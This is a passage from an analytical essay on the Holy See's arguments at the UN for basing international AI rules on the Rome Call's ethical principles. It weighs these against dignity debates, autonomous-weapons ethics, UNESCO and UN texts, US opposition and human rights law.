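The American bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in *Dignity is a useless concept* (2003) that in medical ethics the word means no more than respect for persons and their autonomy, so doctors could drop it without losing anything. The legal scholar Christopher McCrudden was more sympathetic in *Human Dignity and Judicial Interpretation of Human Rights* (2008). He found that courts share a small core of meaning: each person has intrinsic worth, others must respect it, and the state exists for the sake of individuals. Beyond that, judges disagree about what dignity requires.

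A French case shows how far people can differ over what dignity means. In 1995 France's highest administrative court upheld a ban on "dwarf-tossing", a bar entertainment, as an affront to human dignity. Manuel Wackenheim, the man customers threw, replied that dignity consisted in having a job and that he had lost his because of the ban.

The Catholic account is more definite than Macklin's criticism suggests. In his 2023 speech, Francis argued that nobody should use a person's past behaviour to deny them the chance to change. A city that let an algorithm refuse someone housing for life over a theft at nineteen would break this rule. Macklin could answer that ordinary fairness gives the same result, and she might be right, but the rule is still specific enough to settle this case.

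Dignity is much less help when every option leaves someone worse off. The 200 patients waiting for 75 operations all have the same worth, so their worth can't determine who goes first. The ban Caccia wanted on autonomous weapons doesn't require ranking people, but governments can agree that every person has intrinsic worth and still disagree about whether a machine violates it by killing someone whom a soldier could lawfully have killed. McCrudden's shared core doesn't settle that disagreement, so Caccia needs the further premise about recognition, which is harder to defend to a government that doesn't already believe it.

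### Would a machine spare more civilians?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks robots might eventually behave better than people do in war, though he doesn't claim they would be perfect. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he pointed out that a robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold fire until it is sure of its target. It also does not get angry or want revenge. He cited a US Army survey from Iraq in which about one in ten soldiers and marines admitted to mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property.

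One reply to Arkin is that safer strikes can still kill more people if there are more of them. In *Antiqua et Nova* the Vatican warned that autonomous weapons make war easier to wage and so weaken the principle of war as a last resort. Suppose soldiers carry out 100 strikes and kill 20 civilians. Machines that halved the rate would kill 10 in the same number of strikes, but they would kill 30 if commanders ordered 300 strikes because their own troops were no longer at risk. Nobody knows whether the real numbers would be similar, so the reply weakens Arkin's case but does not refute it.

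Some of the benefit is also available without letting a machine decide to kill. A person could decide to attack, while software could only block the attack, for instance when sensors detected children nearby. Arkin's own design included an "ethical governor" that could suppress fire. Nothing in the Catholic argument seems to rule out software limited to blocking attacks.

The most serious difficulty for an absolute ban is the case in which a fully autonomous weapon kills fewer civilians overall than soldiers with the best software. Arkin has supported a moratorium until machines can meet that standard, so for now he and the Holy See want something similar. Once machines met it, he and the Holy See would disagree. The Holy See could no longer rely on the claim that machines judge badly, and would have to argue that a human being should make the decision even if more innocent people, who also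 have dignity, died as a result. Its 2025 statements do not seem to address this case.

### Are there better arguments for a ban?

Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist who opposes autonomous weapons, doubts that dignity is the best reason to ban them. In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019), she noted that many other ways of killing people in war also fail to respect their dignity. A pilot who bombs a building from high altitude, for example, does not recognize the people inside as individuals either. She preferred to argue that the weapons may be unable to tell civilians from combatants, as the law of war requires, and that they could make the world less stable.

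Caccia can accept much of this. He listed legal, security and humanitarian objections alongside the ethical one, and his criticism of landmines suggests he was willing to apply the principle to older weapons. But he put the ethical objection "above all", which Sharkey would not do.

Her order is probably better for winning votes in Geneva. A government that has no interest in Catholic ideas about conscience may still fear an arms race, or a weapon that can't recognize a surrendering soldier. But engineers might one day fix that flaw, and a ban that relied on it would then lose much of its support. Caccia's argument would still hold if the machines improved, but only among governments that already accept that a person must make the decision to kill.

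## The Rome Call as a basis for international rules

In May 2025 the Holy See asked governments at the UN to base their rules for AI on the principles of the Rome Call, which companies, religious leaders and an Italian minister had already signed. This was a more modest request than a ban on autonomous weapons, which would require governments to accept a moral premise that many of them do not share.

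### The argument of 6 May 2025

The organizers of a special UN meeting on AI asked how policymakers, companies, academics and civil society could balance regulation with innovation. In a statement that Catholic coverage attributes to Caccia, the Holy See (2025) replied that because AI poses many risks, the international community has a responsibility "to regulate the use of AI in its many forms".

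The last four words echo Pope Francis, whose World Day of Peace message for 2024 urged governments to adopt a binding treaty on AI. The New York statement repeated his phrase but left out the treaty. Archbishop Ettore Balestrero (2024), the Holy See's observer at the UN in Geneva, had stayed closer to Francis's position. In *Progress made in the implementation of and follow-up to WSIS outcomes*, from October 2024, he asked a UN commission to help complete an ethical framework that would "underpin an international instrument" on AI.

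The next step in the May argument is that regulation must rest on common ethical principles, because innovation should serve the common good. This is plausible but not strictly true, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their nuclear missiles without sharing a moral outlook. Common principles help most when something happens that the rule-makers did not foresee, which is likely with AI.

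The Holy See then offered the Rome Call as "a concrete example of stakeholders coming together to define an ethical basis". The example shows that a software company, a UN agency and a Vatican academy can agree on a list of principles. But anyone who disliked the list could decline to sign it, and signing required little. Fortune (2020) noted on the day of the launch that Facebook, Google and Amazon were missing.

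The Holy See concluded from this that the ethical basis "will be essential for future regulatory frameworks", and that common principles can also guide the UN's new Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue. "Essential" is too strong, because although the Call may well be useful to lawmakers, they could start from another list of principles. Balestrero had made a very similar case seven months earlier without mentioning the Call.

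### The warning of 7 May 2025

The next day Caccia warned a UN forum on science and technology of two harms that could follow if AI became the standard way to solve problems. He took the first from what Francis called the technocratic paradigm, the habit of treating every problem as solvable by technology alone. People who always turn to AI may stop turning to each other, which would weaken "solidarity, mutual help and debate". For example, tenants whose heating failed might once have met on the stairs and confronted the landlord together. If each tenant asks an app instead, they may all get good advice without ever meeting.

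The other harm is inequality, because basic services that run only on AI may favour people who can already afford advanced, personalized tools. Caccia gave the example of health care, warning of "medicine for the rich", a phrase he took from *Antiqua et Nova*. A town could replace its public nurse with a free chatbot while wealthier patients kept their doctors and bought a better chatbot.

Caccia asked the international community to set "common ethical guardrails" as it designed the new UN bodies, and again cited the Rome Call. The Call's principle of inclusion applies to the unequal town, but none of its six principles applies to the lonely tenants, because their app could be transparent, unbiased, reliable and private. Caccia needs the wider Catholic idea of the common good to object to that app, and that idea is harder to write into a regulation.

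The Holy See also listed different principles on the two days. On 6 May it named every principle on the 2020 list except security: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability and privacy. On 7 May Caccia named only transparency, impartiality, inclusion and accountability. He gave these as examples in a three-minute speech, so the omissions probably mean little.

The change from "responsibility" to "accountability" would matter more in a law. Anyone drafting a treaty from the Rome Call would first have to choose between the Pontifical Academy for Life's 2020 wording and the stricter wording on the RenAIssance Foundation's website.

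### Two earlier approaches

The Call had played a much smaller part in Caccia's address of February 2024. There, in the text published by the Holy See (2024), he praised governments for six other initiatives:

- UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence
- the AI principles of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies
- the principles of the G20, the group of large economies
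- the G7 leaders' statement on the Hiroshima AI Process
- the Bletchley Declaration, which both the United States and China joined at a British summit in 2023
- the European Union's AI Act

Only the last of these is a binding law. Caccia mentioned the Rome Call several paragraphs later, in one sentence that was mostly about who had signed it. He did not list its principles or suggest basing rules on them. By May 2025 governments were negotiating the design of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, which may explain why a ready-made list of principles was now more useful to the Holy See.

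On 26 September 2023, Archbishop Gallagher, the Vatican's foreign minister, told the UN General Assembly that the Holy See supported the idea of an international AI organization. It would help countries exchange science and technology for peaceful uses and promote "the common good and integral human development", according to *Vatican presses world leaders at UN to work on rules*, an Associated Press story in The Star. The International Atomic Energy Agency does something similar for nuclear technology, but it also inspects reactors. The passage that the story quotes does not propose inspections for AI.

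### How common the principles are

If the Rome Call is to serve as a common basis, its principles should resemble what governments have already accepted. This can be checked against UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which its member states adopted in November 2021; the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024); and the Global Digital Compact.

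| Rome Call | UNESCO, 2021 | UN General Assembly, March 2024 | Global Digital Compact, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Transparency and explainability, to a degree that suits the context | Notice and explanation for people whom automated decisions affect | A transparent approach from design to decommissioning |
| Inclusion | Benefits accessible to all | "Inclusive" systems; help for developing countries | Closing digital divides |
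| Responsibility | People or legal entities always answerable | Redress and accountability | Accountability and human oversight |
| Impartiality | Less bias, and a remedy for its victims | Finding and reducing bias in data | Data standards that guard against bias |
| Reliability | No separate principle; partly under safety | "Reliable" systems; testing before release | Partly under "trustworthy" AI |
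| Security and privacy | A principle for each | "Privacy preserving" systems; security safeguards | Data protection and secure AI |

The Call's list closely matches these texts, so governments that accepted them would have little reason to reject it. But they accepted them knowing that the texts required little of them. UNESCO's members apply the recommendation "on a voluntary basis", and the Assembly encouraged states to act "where appropriate, in line with their national priorities".

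UNESCO's text would arguably serve Caccia better than the Rome Call. It makes the "inviolable and inherent dignity of every human" the foundation of human rights, and says that life and death decisions should not, as a rule, "be ceded to AI systems", a rule the Call lacks. It also rules out AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. When two principles conflict, it tells governments to weigh what is proportionate in the particular case and stay within human rights law.

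Companies and religious leaders have signed the Rome Call but not UNESCO's text. That made the Call a reasonable answer to the question on 6 May about how governments and everyone else could work together. It is a weaker answer to the question of which text lawmakers should start from.

### Why the match does not show influence

Most of the ideas in the table were in circulation before the Rome Call was launched in February 2020. The OECD and the G20 adopted their principles in 2019, and UNESCO's members ordered work on their recommendation in November of that year, three months before the launch. All three UN texts came after the Call, but this doesn't by itself show that the UN followed its lead.

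Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena had by then collected 84 sets of AI guidelines. In *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), they found transparency in 73 of them, and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy in more than half. No principle appeared in all 84. Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues reviewed 200 documents in *Worldwide AI ethics* (2023), and transparency was again the most common principle.

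The Rome Call and the UN texts probably resemble each other because their drafters drew on the same earlier work. The principles that nearly everyone shared were not specifically Catholic. Jobin and her colleagues found human dignity, the principle that mattered most to Caccia, in only 13 of the 84 documents, though others may have expressed it in different terms.

A mention of the Rome Call, or use of its more unusual expressions, would be clearer evidence of influence. The Assembly's 2024 resolution took note of UNESCO's recommendation by name but does not seem to have mentioned the Call, and expressions such as "duty of explanation" don't seem to have passed into any of the three texts. A negotiator's notes could still show that the Call influenced the drafting. Caccia's argument does not depend on such influence, because a list of principles can be a good basis for rules even if nobody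 has used it yet.

### Governments that reject global governance

The harder problem for Caccia is that governments can share principles and still refuse to be bound by common rules. The United States had introduced the Assembly's resolution of March 2024, but by September 2025, under a new president, its position was very different. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that his government rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". Axios (2025) pointed out that the United States might therefore stay out of any global agreement on handling AI disasters.

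In February 2026 the American delegation asked for a recorded vote on the forty members of the Scientific Panel. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against, according to the UN's meeting record. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach" and wanted the UN to return to peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. The Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* noted that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China. Kratsios repeated the rejection at a summit in New Delhi a week later and said that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control" (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)).

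A good argument supports this position. If thirty countries each regulate AI differently, everyone can see which rules work, while a mistake in a single global rule would apply everywhere and take years of negotiation to correct. Rival governments could also use a global body to slow American companies. Even Catholic teaching offers some support, since its principle of subsidiarity leaves decisions to the smallest group able to make them.

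The same principle also explains where the argument fails. Thirty national regulators cannot handle a system that a company releases in the least strict country and anyone can then download. The panel that the United States voted against can only assess evidence, so the American objection applies much better to a future treaty.

The United States should have no objection to the Rome Call itself, because it is voluntary and several of its best-known signatories are American companies. Objections would arise only if governments turned it into international rules, as Caccia wanted.

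A vote in late November 2026 shows that the shared wording settles little. Russia proposed a resolution on AI governance with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. According to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), the draft includes a commitment to respect, protect and promote human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems. The Assembly had accepted this commitment in almost the same words in 2024, when the United States proposed it.

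This time the Assembly's economic committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026)). Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The European Union complained that the draft would influence another UN negotiation before that negotiation had properly begun. The full Assembly was due to take up the text in December.

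### Development first

For many poorer countries, getting access to AI is more urgent than regulating it. When the Assembly appointed the panel, Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the UN's main bloc of developing countries, asked for "fair inclusion" in shaping the rules. China wanted the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Zambia abstained on the Russian draft because nobody had secured the money for the poorest countries to take part properly in the second Global Dialogue.

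A rural clinic with four hours of electricity a day needs power, a connection and software in the local language before it can benefit from a right to an explainable diagnosis. Countries that already have these are also likely to write rules that suit their own companies, so a government that joins the talks ten years late may find the rules protect its competitors.

The Holy See accepts most of this. In his 2024 statement, Balestrero asked for technical assistance, more computing capacity in developing countries and affordable internet access in remote areas. These requests are more practical than anything in the Rome Call, whose signatories agreed that everyone should benefit from AI but did not say who would pay for it. But access alone is not enough, because a government could introduce cheap AI quickly, use it to watch its critics and describe any objection as an obstacle to development.

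### Law instead of ethics

Some legal scholars think the search for common principles is unnecessary because governments already have them in treaties. Lorna McGregor, Daragh Murray and Vivian Ng argued in *International human rights law as a framework for algorithmic accountability* (2019) that human rights law defines harm, assigns duties to states, sets expectations for companies and gives victims a remedy. A list of ethical principles at most defines harm.

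A Dutch case shows a court enforcing transparency, one of the Rome Call's principles. The government had used a system called SyRI to combine personal data and flag people who might be committing welfare fraud. On 5 February 2020, three weeks before the Call's launch, a court in The Hague stopped its use because the law behind it violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges objected partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked.

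According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal foundation, critics of the Global Digital Compact have made the related complaint that human rights law plays too small a part in its objectives, and successive drafts became vaguer as diplomats looked for consensus.

Human rights law also has gaps. It mainly binds governments, while companies build most AI, and it works best where people can take their government to an independent court. The Holy See can support both ethics and law, and it took part as an observer in drafting the Council of Europe's binding convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in September 2024. The lawyers' objection still weakens the second step of the May argument. If regulation needs a common basis, the human rights treaties are a stronger candidate than the Rome Call, because most governments have ratified them.

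### One word, several meanings

Both routes rest on human dignity. UNESCO's members, human rights treaties and the Vatican all describe it as fundamental, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. The Vatican's *Dignitas Infinita* counts abortion, surrogacy and gender theory among the offences against dignity. Many governments that endorse dignity at the UN protect legal abortion, and some would say they do so for the sake of women's dignity.

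The Holy See is well aware of the problem. At the 1995 UN conference on women in Beijing, it put on record that it understood "gender" to refer to biological sexual identity, male or female. It took a similar approach to "reproductive rights" in the Pact for the Future.

The disagreement could easily extend to AI. Governments might agree that health chatbots must respect human dignity. If a pregnant sixteen-year-old then asked a chatbot where she could get an abortion, one regulator would require an accurate answer and the Holy See would object to it, both on the basis of that same rule. UNESCO's recommendation has a policy area on gender, which may be one reason the Holy See prefers to promote the Rome Call, although Caccia praised UNESCO's text without reservation in 2024.

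### What followed

The Holy See's next statements in New York on AI relied on other texts. In December 2025 the Holy See (2025) addressed a UN review of twenty years of digital policy. It welcomed the section on human rights and ethics in the document governments had negotiated and quoted Pope Leo twice, but did not mention the Rome Call.

On 7 May 2026, exactly a year after Caccia's speech, the Holy See (2026) told the same annual forum that algorithms should be trustworthy, secure, robust and transparent to reduce bias. These requirements cover much of the Rome Call's list, but the Holy See took them from *Antiqua et Nova*. On 19 June, the Holy See (2026) told the Scientific Panel's co-chairs that ethics must shape technology "from the outset". This is the central idea of algorethics, which the Holy See took this time from *Magnifica Humanitas*.

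Three short statements that omit the Rome Call are not enough to show that the Holy See has dropped it. Its diplomats usually quote Rome's most recent publications, and since 2025 they have had a new pope to quote. Balestrero had also left out the Call in October 2024, before the Holy See praised it in New York.

Balestrero spoke again on 7 July 2026, at the first Global Dialogue in Geneva. He wanted humans to oversee every critical choice an automated system makes, and a chain of accountability from the system's developers to those who deploy it. The Vatican News report of his speech does not mention the Rome Call, though he may have mentioned it in a passage that was not quoted. He also warned about the power of a few large corporations at a time of "an obvious lack of ethical frameworks". This is hard to reconcile with the May 2025 claim that companies and governments had already come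 together to define an ethical basis, unless Balestrero meant frameworks that companies must obey.
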